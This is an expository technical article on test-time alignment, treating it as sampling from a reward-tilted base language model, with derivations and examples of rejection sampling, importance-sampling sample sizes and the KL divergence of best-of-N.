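# Test-time alignment as sampling from a reward-tilted model: how many samples and how accurate a value estimate are needed

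## What is test-time alignment by reweighting a base model's outputs?

Test-time alignment steers a trained language model while it generates text, without changing the model itself. A separate procedure draws candidate outputs from the model, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to return. One version aims to return each possible output with probability proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows with its score. The computation needed to sample from this distribution depends on how many draws the procedure takes from the model and how good the scores are.

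A language model, for this purpose, is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it produces a response y = (y_1, …, y_H) in H steps, where each step adds a token (a word or a piece of a word) or a block of tokens. The model is autoregressive, meaning that it draws each step from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on everything before that step:

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y_1 | x) · π_ref(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_ref(y_H | x, y_1, …, y_{H−1}).

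π_ref is the base policy, meaning the unmodified trained model ("policy" is a term from reinforcement learning), and H is the horizon. Single steps are easy to compute, but computing the full distribution over responses is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of length 100.

The score is a reward r(x, y), a number assigned to a finished response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists agreement with human preference, a proof checker and a suite of unit tests as examples of what a reward could represent. It also distinguishes the true reward from the reward model, an imperfect approximation that an algorithm can query. Here r is the reward that defines the target, and the algorithm can evaluate it exactly.

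Developers usually train a model further to make it favour high rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of texts and then adjust the language model's weights to raise the reward. This training happens once and applies to every later prompt. Steering during generation takes extra computation on each prompt, but it leaves the weights unchanged and lets the user switch to a different reward at any time.

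### The objective and its solution

If the only aim were to maximize expected reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, or split it among ties. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it happens even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. In practice, it makes text repetitive and less fluent, and researchers have observed it in tasks from translation to code generation.

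The common remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures the move: it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. With the prompt fixed and dropped from the notation, the objective becomes

J_β(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is the average under π and the temperature β > 0 is the price per unit of divergence.

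A short derivation of the maximiser appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Treat each π(y) as a variable, add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Apart from the reward and the logarithm, every term here is the same for all responses. So log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating gives

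π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_{π_ref}[exp(r(y)/β)].

This is the tilted distribution. The factor exp(r/β) is the tilt, written τ, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

The same formula shows how much any other policy loses. Solved for the reward, it reads r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel:

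J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The maximum is therefore β log Z, only π* reaches it, and

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The appendix of Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), works this out for β = 1. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the general identity to treat regularised reward maximisation and approximate sampling as one problem. A procedure that samples exactly from π* maximises the regularised reward, and one that nearly maximises it samples from a distribution close to π*. How close depends on β. At β = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a KL divergence of 1 from π*, even though the shortfall is small on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

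The exponential form also arises when the divergence is capped rather than penalised. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) maximise reward subject to a hard cap on the divergence. When the cap binds, the solution belongs to the same family of tilted distributions, and the cap determines β, with a lower cap giving a larger β.

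Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as prior, the tilt as evidence and π* as posterior. Fine-tuning is then variational inference, a search for the weights whose distribution is closest to the posterior, while methods that act during generation try to sample from the posterior. In practice, this helps distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to sample from the right one. Query bounds for exact rewards concern only the sampling failure, so they don't rule out bad text caused by a misguided reward, which even a perfect sampler would produce.

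### Yes-or-no rewards

Many rewards are binary, such as whether a proof checks or a text obeys a rule. The tilt can then be the reward itself, τ(y) = r(y) ∈ {0, 1}. Failed responses get probability zero and successful ones keep their relative probabilities, so π* is the base policy conditioned on success. The constant Z becomes p, the probability that a single draw from the base policy succeeds.

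Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, single out this filtered distribution as the ideal target for problems with a verifier. Among all distributions that always answer correctly, it is the one closest to the base model in KL divergence. It is also the limit of the exponential tilt as β goes to zero. At a positive β some failures survive, because the tilted distribution succeeds with probability

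p · e^{1/β} / (p · e^{1/β} + 1 − p).

If a base model succeeds once in a hundred tries, the reweighted model succeeds less than 3 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99.5 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

### Why the whole distribution and not the best response

Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where one may care only about the best output. They say it lets a user measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Procedures that draw many outputs and compare them often do better.

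Diversity has a practical use when a model is allowed several attempts at a problem. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof, and tested it on 200 others. After training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the prover succeeded on its first attempt far more often than the model it started from, but by 16 attempts per problem the starting model had overtaken it. On one problem they examined closely, all 16 proofs from the GRPO-trained model were identical. Their default GRPO run set β to zero, so it is close to the pure reward maximisation that Korbak and colleagues warn about; a run with β = 0.1 kept more of the starting model's diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the way training approximates the target. Minimising KL(π ‖ π*) within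 a limited family of models heavily penalises giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the target, but only lightly penalises missing outputs that are likely under it. Sampling exactly from π* would avoid this bias.

The target itself may still be narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to specify targets that concentrate their probability mass. When two responses have equal rewards, the tilt cancels, so if the base model prefers one by 1,000 to 1, the target does too. Sampling from π* therefore preserves the base model's variety among equally good answers but cannot add to it. When rewards differ, a weak penalty can make the target strongly favor the higher-reward response. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of only 0.05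 multiplies the odds in its favor by about 150.

Sampling can earn more than beam search even when reward is the only criterion. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with uniformly random strings of zeros and ones of even length H. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its whole second half is zeros and 0 otherwise, while every string that starts with 1 earns only 2^{1−H/2}. On average, the strings starting with 1 score twice as high. Beam search keeps only the best-scoring beginnings at each step, so it discards every string that starts with 0 unless it keeps exponentially many candidates, even when its scores are the exact average rewards. When it discards them, its final reward is close to zero. Sampling in proportion to π_ref · r earns at least 1/3 on average. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search does better in other cases, so the example shows only that greedy methods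 are not always better.

### Distances and coverage

Guarantees for samplers usually bound one of three divergences between the output distribution and the target. For distributions p and q:

- Total variation distance, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|, is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the expected rewards under p and q differ by at most R_max · TV(p, q).
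- KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log(p(y)/q(y))], is the average log ratio. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if p allows a response that q rules out.
- The χ²-divergence, χ²(p ‖ q) = E_q[(p(y)/q(y))²] − 1, squares the ratio and so reacts much more strongly to responses that q makes rare.

Total variation distance (TV), KL divergence and χ²-divergence satisfy 2 · TV² ≤ KL ≤ χ². A small χ²-divergence therefore implies a small KL divergence, which implies a small total variation distance, but the reverse implications do not hold in general.

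The cost of sampling depends more on how often the base policy already produces what the target asks for. Researchers call this coverage and measure it with probability ratios. Sequence-level coverage takes the worst ratio over complete responses:

C_seq = max_y π*(y) / π_ref(y).

With rewards between 0 and R_max and the exponential tilt, it never exceeds exp(R_max/β), however long the responses are. Action-level coverage takes the worst ratio for a single step, over all positions and all beginnings:

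C_act = max π*(y_h | y_1, …, y_{h−1}) / π_ref(y_h | y_1, …, y_{h−1}).

Average coverage replaces the maximum with a mean under the policy in question:

C_avg(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

Huang and colleagues use the average version because they study a different quantity, the regret against a fixed comparator policy π_c, which can be any policy with a high true reward. The regret is the expected true reward of π_c minus that of the algorithm, with no KL term. The average can be far smaller than the maximum. For example, if π gives probability 0.001 to a response that the base policy produces once in a million draws, the maximum ratio is at least 1,000, but that response adds only 1 to the average.

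Since a response's ratio is the product of its step ratios, C_seq is at most C_act raised to the power H. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that C_seq can reach this bound, with C_seq at 2^H and C_act at 2. They also state that C_act never exceeds C_seq, which is not quite right under their definition, because the maximum in C_act includes beginnings that are rare under the target. Suppose half of the base model's responses start well and always succeed, while the other half start badly and succeed only through a continuation of probability 1/1000. Then C_seq is about 2 and C_act is 1,000. But in the long-response problems that matter most here, C_seq is much larger than C_act.

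### A running example with three letters

Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy problem in which each of these quantities has a simple formula. Responses are strings of H letters from {a, b, c}. The base policy is uniform over all 3^H strings, and the reward is 1 for a string without c and 0 otherwise. With the reward as the tilt, π* is uniform over the 2^H strings without c.

| Quantity | Formula | H = 10 | H = 100 |
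|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one base draw succeeds | (2/3)^H | 0.017 | 2.5 × 10^−18 |
| TV(π*, π_ref) | 1 − (2/3)^H | 0.983 | almost 1 |
| KL(π* ‖ π_ref) | H · log(3/2) | 4.05 | 40.5 |
| C_seq, and also C_avg(π*) | (3/2)^H | 57.7 | 4.1 × 10^17 |
| C_act | 3/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two kinds of coverage for whole strings are equal because every successful string has the same ratio. An exponential tilt approaches this target only if β shrinks as strings get longer. Strings without c make up about half of the tilted distribution when e^{1/β} = (3/2)^H, or β ≈ 0.025 for H = 100.

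A person who knows the rule would never write c. The example is hard because the algorithm is not given the rule and gets information about it only from the answers to its queries.

### What an algorithm may ask

A query is one draw from the base model or one evaluation of a score. Depending on the paper, an algorithm may draw complete responses, draw the next token after any prefix it chooses, or read the probabilities the base model assigns. It may also query the reward of a finished response, or a value estimate V̂, which scores an unfinished response by approximating the average tilt of its completions.

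*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the narrowest of these models. The algorithm draws complete, independent responses and receives the reward model's score for each one, which suits software built to generate many responses in parallel. Huang and colleagues also give the algorithm the probability of each response it draws, and they call this the sample-and-evaluate framework. Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score, can be run under either model.

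Other work lets the algorithm evaluate partial outputs. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) allows it to sample next tokens from any prefix and query a reward model at that prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues allow it to sample next tokens, read their probabilities and query value estimates, and they treat the cases with and without access to the true tilt separately.

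A lower bound depends on which kinds of query the algorithm can make. To prove one, a theorist typically constructs several problems that have different targets but give nearly the same answers to the permitted queries, so that no algorithm can tell them apart with few queries. Allowing one more kind of query may make them easy to tell apart. For example, suppose the base policy is uniform over strings of H zeros and ones, and the reward is 1 for a single secret string and 0 for all others. An algorithm that can only draw complete strings needs on the order of 2^H draws, because each failed draw rules out only one string. An algorithm that can also make exact value queries needs only H of them. It can find the first digit by checking whether the value of the beginning "0" is positive, then find each later digit the same way. The exponential bound therefore does not apply to this second algorithm.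 In general, a lower bound proved for one set of query types also holds for algorithms with fewer types, but not necessarily for algorithms with more.

Rohatgi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which no number of queries is enough. The value estimates have a small mean-squared error but carry no information about a large part of the target. They assume that the algorithm cannot check the true reward of a finished response. An algorithm that can check it has enough information to sample correctly, though doing so may take a very large amount of computation.

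The number of queries needed also depends on what is known about the target distribution in advance. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, prove that an algorithm with approximate value estimates needs close to H² queries when the target could be any distribution. Fewer are enough when the target belongs to a known, sufficiently small class.

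Papers also measure computation in different units. Huang and colleagues count complete responses, each of which takes H next-token draws. Golowich and colleagues count finding the probability of an entire string as one query, because one pass through a typical model returns the probabilities of all its tokens. In the three-letter example with H = 10, drawing complete strings until one succeeds takes about 58 strings on average, or 577 letters. With exact value queries, an algorithm can reject each c as it appears, so it needs only about 15 letters and 15 value queries on average.

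## How many complete responses must be drawn from the base model?

Drawing strings until one contains no c is the simplest case of rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. The method turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them at random. Suppose that the reward is exact and that the algorithm can score only finished responses. The cost then depends on the ratio

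w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y) = τ(y)/Z,

whose largest value is C_seq. Write KL for KL(π* ‖ π_ref) and χ² for χ²(π* ‖ π_ref).

### Rejection sampling

The algorithm fixes a number M at least as large as C_seq and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a response y from π_ref.
2. With probability w(y)/M, accept y, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise discard y and go back to the first step.

A single round draws and accepts a given y with probability π_ref(y) · w(y)/M, which equals π*(y)/M. Summing this over all responses gives 1/M, the probability that the round accepts a response. Dividing π*(y)/M by 1/M gives π*(y), the probability of y given acceptance, so an accepted response follows the target distribution exactly.

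The same calculation gives the cost. All of N rounds fail with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most e^{−N/M}. With M = C_seq, a budget of

N = C_seq · log(1/δ)

draws therefore keeps the risk of returning nothing below δ. The average wait for the first acceptance is C_seq draws, and each tenfold cut in δ adds about 2.3 · C_seq to the budget.

The algorithm does not require Z. It can accept y with probability τ(y)/τ_max, where τ_max is any upper bound on the tilt. For the exponential tilt, this probability is exp((r(y) − R_max)/β). The average number of draws is then τ_max/Z, which equals C_seq if some response attains the bound. A bound ten times too high requires ten times as many draws. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same acceptance rule at each step of generation and notes that a small β makes it infeasible.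 For rewards between 0 and 1, the general guarantee of e^{1/β} draws is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 3 · 10^43 at β = 0.01.

That guarantee is often far too pessimistic. If one percent of the base policy's responses earn the maximum reward, then Z is at least 0.01 · e^{R_max/β}, and rejection sampling needs at most 100 draws on average however small β is. It needs many more when high rewards are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) tested language models that had to obey a grammar and found that fewer than 1 percent of outputs were valid in 500 attempts per benchmark, so each valid output took more than 100 draws on average. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reports that adaptive rejection sampling, which avoids repeating past failures, still rejected over 99 percent of draws after 1,000 samples in some software-testing benchmarks.

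Sometimes a valid upper bound on w is unknown or too large to use. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) proposes running the procedure with a smaller M and accepting every response whose ratio exceeds it. The output distribution is proportional to the smaller of π*(y) and M · π_ref(y). Sampling is faster, but responses with ratios above M are sampled too rarely.

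### Accepting a small error

Allowing a small error in the output distribution can reduce the number of draws needed. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) ask how many independent draws N from the base model are needed to return a response whose distribution is within total variation distance ε of the target. They consider every rule that selects one of the N draws, including rules that use randomness and know the base and target distributions completely.

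Their answer depends on how one measures the distance between target and base policy. Take a convex function f with f(1) = f′(1) = 0 and define the f-divergence

D_f = E_{π_ref}[f(w(y))].

The choice f(x) = x log x − x + 1 gives KL, and f(x) = (x − 1)² gives χ². Block and Polyanskiy prove that a suitable rule exists whenever N is at least 2 and

N ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) · log(2/ε) · (f′)⁻¹(4 · D_f/ε).

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of draws is (f′)⁻¹(D_f/ε), where (f′)⁻¹(u) is the point at which the slope of f reaches u.

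For KL, the slope f′(x) = log x has inverse e^u, so sampling takes about exp(KL/ε) draws. For χ², the slope 2(x − 1) has inverse 1 + u/2, so it takes about χ²/ε draws. The first count grows exponentially in 1/ε and the second linearly. For a target with KL = 2 and χ² = 50, the KL formula gives 5 · 10^8 draws at ε = 0.1 and the χ² formula gives 500. Halving ε raises these counts to 2 · 10^17 and 1,000.

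The Rényi divergences, D_λ = log(E_{π_ref}[w^λ])/(λ − 1) for λ > 1, lie between the two. Larger values of λ give more weight to large ratios.

| Quantity with a known bound | Draws for total variation error ε, up to constants and log factors |
|---|---|
| Largest ratio, C_seq | C_seq |
| Rényi divergence, D_λ | exp(D_λ) · ε^{−1/(λ−1)} |
| χ²-divergence | χ²/ε |
| KL divergence | exp(KL/ε), up to a constant in the exponent |
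| Total variation distance | no finite number suffices |

The proof of the upper bound chooses a cutoff M and deletes from the target every response with w(y) > M, since these responses make rejection sampling require many draws. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The total variation distance between the old and new targets is exactly π*(w > M), the probability that the old target gave to the deleted responses. As long as this is small, the largest ratio of the new target to the base model is at most slightly above M, so rejection sampling needs about M · log(1/ε) draws.

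It remains to choose M so that the deleted probability is at most about ε. For χ² this is a one-line argument. The average of w under π* is 1 + χ², so by Markov's inequality π*(w > M) is at most (1 + χ²)/M, and M = (1 + χ²)/ε is enough. For a general f, Block and Polyanskiy use the fact that f(s)/s increases once s is above 1. Hence s ≤ f(s) · M/f(M) for every s > M, and averaging over the base policy gives

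π*(w > M) = E_{π_ref}[w · 1{w > M}] ≤ D_f · M/f(M),

where 1{w > M} is 1 if w > M and 0 otherwise. For KL, f(M)/M is at least log M − 1, so M = exp(1 + KL/ε) deletes at most ε. The exponential appears because KL controls only the average of log w, and a bound on log w has to be exponentiated to give a bound on w. The theorem has a less favourable 4 · KL/ε in the exponent because Block and Polyanskiy simplify the bound to cover every f with one formula.

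### Why no selection rule does better

The lower bound starts from a simple count. A given response y is among N draws with probability at most N · π_ref(y). A rule that returns one of its draws cannot return y more often than that, however cleverly it chooses. If π*(y) is larger, the rule falls short on y, and adding up the shortfalls gives

TV ≥ Σ_y max(0, π*(y) − N · π_ref(y)).

Matching the target exactly therefore requires N ≥ C_seq. If an algorithm's stopping point depends on the responses drawn so far, its average number of draws must still be at least C_seq, because the expected number of times it draws y is π_ref(y) times that average.

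Block and Polyanskiy then look for a target that makes the shortfall as large as possible for a given divergence. A target with two kinds of response is enough. The base policy produces the "rare" kind with probability ε/N, and the target produces it with probability 2ε. Even a rule that returns a rare response whenever one appears in the N draws does so with probability at most ε, which is at least ε too low. For example, suppose the target gives probability 0.1 to responses that the base policy produces about once in 220,000 draws. KL is then only about 0.9, but after 11,000 draws every rule is still at least 0.05 away from the target. KL stays small because it multiplies the large log ratio by a probability of only 0.1.

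In general, for any ε up to 1/4 and any D above 2f(1/2), some target with D_f ≤ D requires

N ≥ ½ · (f′)⁻¹(D/(2ε)).

The threshold 2f(1/2) is about 0.31 for KL and 0.5 for χ². The hard target in this construction changes with N, but Block and Polyanskiy also construct a single target that stays hard for all large N. This second result has a slightly weaker bound and requires a mild growth condition on f, which KL and the Rényi divergences satisfy.

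Both results concern the worst case over all pairs of distributions with divergence at most D. If only KL is known, one cannot guarantee that much fewer than exp(KL/ε) samples are enough, although a particular target may need far fewer. If only the total variation distance is known, no finite number of samples is guaranteed to be enough, because the target could give probability ε to a response that the base policy never produces. A tilt cannot create such a response, but it can raise the probability of one whose base probability is arbitrarily small, so there is still no finite guarantee from total variation alone.

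The two halves of the proof also yield an estimate for an individual target. With N draws, any rule outputs a response with w(y) > 2N at most half as often as the target does, so its error is at least ½ · π*(w > 2N). Truncation at M achieves an error of about π*(w > M) with roughly M draws, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of draws needed for error ε is therefore close to the value that w exceeds with probability about ε when y comes from the target. The divergences bound this value when it cannot be computed directly.

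The upper bound has one practical gap because truncation requires w, and therefore Z. An algorithm that has access only to the tilts must estimate Z, which it can do by averaging the tilts of its draws. The accuracy of this estimate is a question about importance sampling.

### Estimating averages with importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps all N draws and gives them unequal weights. To estimate the average of some function g under π*, such as the expected reward, it computes

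I_N(g) = (1/N) · Σ_i w(y_i) · g(y_i).

When Z is unknown, the self-normalised version divides each tilt by the sum of the tilts:

J_N(g) = Σ_i λ_i · g(y_i), with λ_i = τ(y_i)/Σ_j τ(y_j).

With many draws, no other way of using the same sample does much better in the worst case than self-normalised weighting. *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (Mandal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for distributions over a bounded range of numbers. As the number of draws N goes to infinity, self-normalised weights minimise the worst-case chance that the estimate of the tilted distribution is off by more than a fixed multiple of 1/√N. However, the constants in the paper's error bounds grow exponentially with the strength of the tilt.

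Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that under a certain condition the required number of draws is about exp(KL). For N = exp(KL + t) with t ≥ 0, they prove that the average absolute error of I_N(g) is at most

‖g‖ · (e^{−t/4} + 2 · √P(log w(y) > KL + t/2)),

where y comes from π* and ‖g‖ is the root mean square of g under π*. Conversely, for N = exp(KL − t) and the constant function g = 1, whose true average is 1,

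P(I_N(1) ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^{−t/2} + P(log w(y) ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

I_N(1) is the average tilt divided by Z, so with too few draws the estimate of Z comes out too low.

KL is the mean of log w(y) when y is drawn from the target. If log w(y) is usually within s of that mean, then exp(KL + O(s)) draws are sufficient and exp(KL − O(s)) are necessary. These two counts agree on a logarithmic scale when s is much smaller than KL. This is common for long responses made of many nearly independent steps, because KL grows in proportion to the number of steps H, while s grows only like √H.

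When log w concentrates, a typical response from the target has a ratio w near e^KL. The average of w under the base policy is 1, so by Markov's inequality the base policy produces ratios above e^{KL−s} with probability at most e^{−(KL−s)}. A sample much smaller than e^KL therefore usually contains none of the responses that make up most of the target's probability, and the self-normalised estimate omits them. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a corresponding pair of bounds for this estimate.

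The upper bound is not sharp, as they acknowledge. To bring the term e^{−t/4} down to 0.1, N must be 10,000 times exp(KL).

### Variance and KL as measures of cost

N is traditionally chosen from the variance of the estimate, which for g = 1 is χ²/N. Chatterjee and Diaconis use binomial distributions to show that this can give far more draws than are needed. Suppose a response consists of 100 steps, each a yes or a no, and the base policy chooses each with probability 1/2. If the tilt multiplies the odds of every yes by 4, each step is a yes with probability 0.8 under the target. KL is 19.3, so exp(KL) is about 2 · 10^8, whereas 1 + χ² is about 2 · 10^13. The standard deviation of log w is about 5.5, so the KL count could be off by a factor of several hundred, but the variance count is larger by a factor of about 100,000.

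The gap depends on the problem. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate rare-event probabilities as random noise shrinks to zero. In that setting, the two criteria give the same rates of growth.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives necessary conditions on N from the weights. If N weights sum to one, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log N and their χ²-divergence is at most N − 1. Both maxima occur when one draw carries all the weight. For the weighted sample to represent the target π*, these maxima must be at least about as large as the corresponding divergences of π* from π_ref. So N must be at least roughly exp(KL) and at least roughly 1 + χ².

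1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(KL), so the χ² condition can require more draws. This does not contradict the binomial example, because the two results concern different functions. Sanz-Alonso shows that when N is below 1 + χ², the sample is likely to misestimate either the constant 1 or the average of w. In the binomial example, the average of w under the target is about 2 · 10^13 and depends on very rare responses. Estimating the average of a bounded reward does not require estimating the average of w.

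### Two examples

In the three-letter problem, all successful strings have the same ratio w, so log w is constant under the target, and exp(KL), 1 + χ² and C_seq are equal.

In the second problem, one good response has base probability 10^{−6} and tilt 10^6, and every other response has tilt 1. This is what the exponential tilt gives when the good response earns 1, the others earn 0, and β is about 0.072. The good response adds 1 to the normalising constant and the rest add almost exactly 1, so Z is about 2 and the target returns the good response half the time. The ratio is 500,000 for the good response and 1/2 for the others. Therefore

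KL = ½ · log(500,000) + ½ · log(1/2) ≈ 6.2,

and exp(KL) is 500. But 500 draws contain the good response with probability only 0.0005. Whatever rule then selects among them, the total variation distance from the target is still at least 0.4995.

| | No c, H = 10 | No c, H = 50 | One good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(KL) | 58 | 6.4 · 10^8 | 500 |
| 1 + χ² | 58 | 6.4 · 10^8 | 250,000 |
| C_seq | 58 | 6.4 · 10^8 | 500,000 |
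| Fewest draws for a TV error of 0.01 | 264 | 2.9 · 10^9 | 673,000 |

The last row follows from the best rule for both problems, which is to return a good response as often as possible without exceeding the target's frequency. In the three-letter problem, the error is the chance that no draw succeeds, (1 − 1/C_seq)^N. In the other problem, the draws must include the good response with probability at least 0.49.

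The exp(KL) count of Chatterjee and Diaconis is accurate for the three-letter problem but too small by a factor of about a thousand for the single good response. Their theorem still holds in the second case, but it gives the exp(KL) count only when log w is usually close to its mean under the target. Here log w is either 13.1 or −0.7, each with probability one half, and its mean is 6.2. The probability in their upper bound stays at one half until N reaches 5 · 10^8, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a sample of 500.

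Block and Polyanskiy's theorem covers both problems because it doesn't require concentration. Its KL version is valid but very loose. With ε = 0.1 and H = 10, exp(KL/ε) is about 4 · 10^17 for the three-letter problem, although 133 draws are enough. The χ² version is much closer, since χ²/ε is about 570 for the same problem. For the problem with a single good response, χ²/ε is about 2.5 million, and about 511,000 draws are needed.

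### Estimating the tilted policy's reward and divergence

Before sampling from the tilted policy π*, a developer may want to know its expected reward and how far it is from the base policy. The developer can estimate both from the same N draws, using the self-normalised weights.

For the reward, the estimate is Σ_i λ_i · r(y_i). Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a bound for any function with values between −1 and 1: the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. Rescaled to rewards between 0 and R_max, the root-mean-square error is at most

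R_max · √((1 + χ²)/N).

Reducing the error to a tenth of the reward range therefore takes at most 100 · (1 + χ²) draws, which is about 5,800 for the three-letter problem at H = 10 and 25 million for the single good response. They also prove a partial converse, that some bounded function is badly misestimated when N is too small. In the example with one good response, the reward is such a function. Its average under the target is 0.5, but the estimate from 500 draws is 0 with probability 99.95 percent.

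Those 500 draws would not reveal the problem. Practitioners often monitor the effective sample size, 1/Σ_i λ_i², which is close to N/(1 + χ²) when N is large. If all 500 draws are ordinary responses, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 500, the maximum. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn of the same problem with variances estimated from the sample.

For the divergence, Phan and colleagues study the quantity

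D̂_N = Σ_i λ_i · log(N · λ_i),

which needs only the normalised weights. It is zero when the weights are equal and log N when one draw carries all the weight. As N grows, it converges to KL. They prove that its expected value never exceeds KL by more than log 2, about 0.69, for any N and without any bound on the ratios. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15.

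D̂_N also describes a policy that one can run with a finite budget. Draw N responses, choose one with probabilities λ_1, …, λ_N, and call the distribution of the result π_N. Phan and colleagues prove that

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) ≤ min(E[D̂_N], KL).

Resampling from a finite set therefore never moves further from the base policy, in KL divergence, than the full tilt would. An earlier bound for rewards between 0 and R_max, log(N/(1 + (N − 1) · e^{−R_max/β})), approaches R_max/β as N grows, regardless of where the high rewards lie. The expected value of D̂_N never exceeds this bound and can be much lower.

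One experiment compared the bounds on a problem with eight possible outputs, small enough to compute π_N exactly. It kept the base policy and the reward range fixed and changed only which outputs earned high rewards. The divergence was small when the base policy already favoured those outputs and much larger when they were rare. The average of D̂_N followed the divergence closely, while the earlier bound was the same in every case.

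The guarantee is for the expected value of D̂_N, which has to be estimated by averaging over several independent sets of N draws. In the cases that Phan and colleagues tested, 16 sets were enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 came very close to the true expectation. Estimation is harder in the example with a single good response. With N = 500, the expected value of D̂_N is 0.0031, a tight bound on the true KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) of 0.0026. But the average over 64 sets is exactly 0 about 97 percent of the time, because none of the 32,000 draws is the good response. Even a correct estimate would apply only to the policy that resamples from 500 draws, while the tilted policy has a divergence of 6.2.

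## How close does best-of-N come to the tilted distribution?

Best-of-N is simpler than resampling by weight. It takes N draws from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Its only setting is N, and it needs neither a temperature nor an estimate of Z. The reward is still exact here, so best-of-N does not decline as it does under a flawed reward.

### The distribution of the winner

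Suppose first that the reward varies continuously, so that ties have probability zero. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw from the base policy scores no higher than y. This is the rank of y: a response with F(y) = 0.9 beats 90 percent of what the base policy produces. Best-of-N returns y when one draw is y and the other N − 1 score lower. Any of the N draws can be the winner, so

π_BoN(y) = N · F(y)^{N−1} · π_ref(y).

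*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this formula for continuous rewards. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy, and the same bound holds for any rule that returns one of N draws from that policy.

The KL divergence follows from the same formula. Under the base policy, F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-N it has density N · u^{N−1}, which makes the average of log F(y) equal to −1/N. Therefore

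KL(π_BoN ‖ π_ref) = log N + (N − 1) · E[log F(y)] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which does not depend on the reward function. At N = 16 it gives about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and at N = 10,000 it gives only 8.21.

For real language models, whose responses are discrete, the formula is in general only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this, after years in which researchers quoted the formula as exact. The paper's counterexample is a fair coin whose two sides have rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the better side with probability 1 − 2^{−N}, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

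The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to contain repeats. If no response has base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is below 0.005 for N = 16 and δ = 10^{−5}. The error becomes large once N is big enough for the top response to appear many times among the draws. They found the formula loose even at N of about 20 when they gave the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", for which a few answers have most of the probability.

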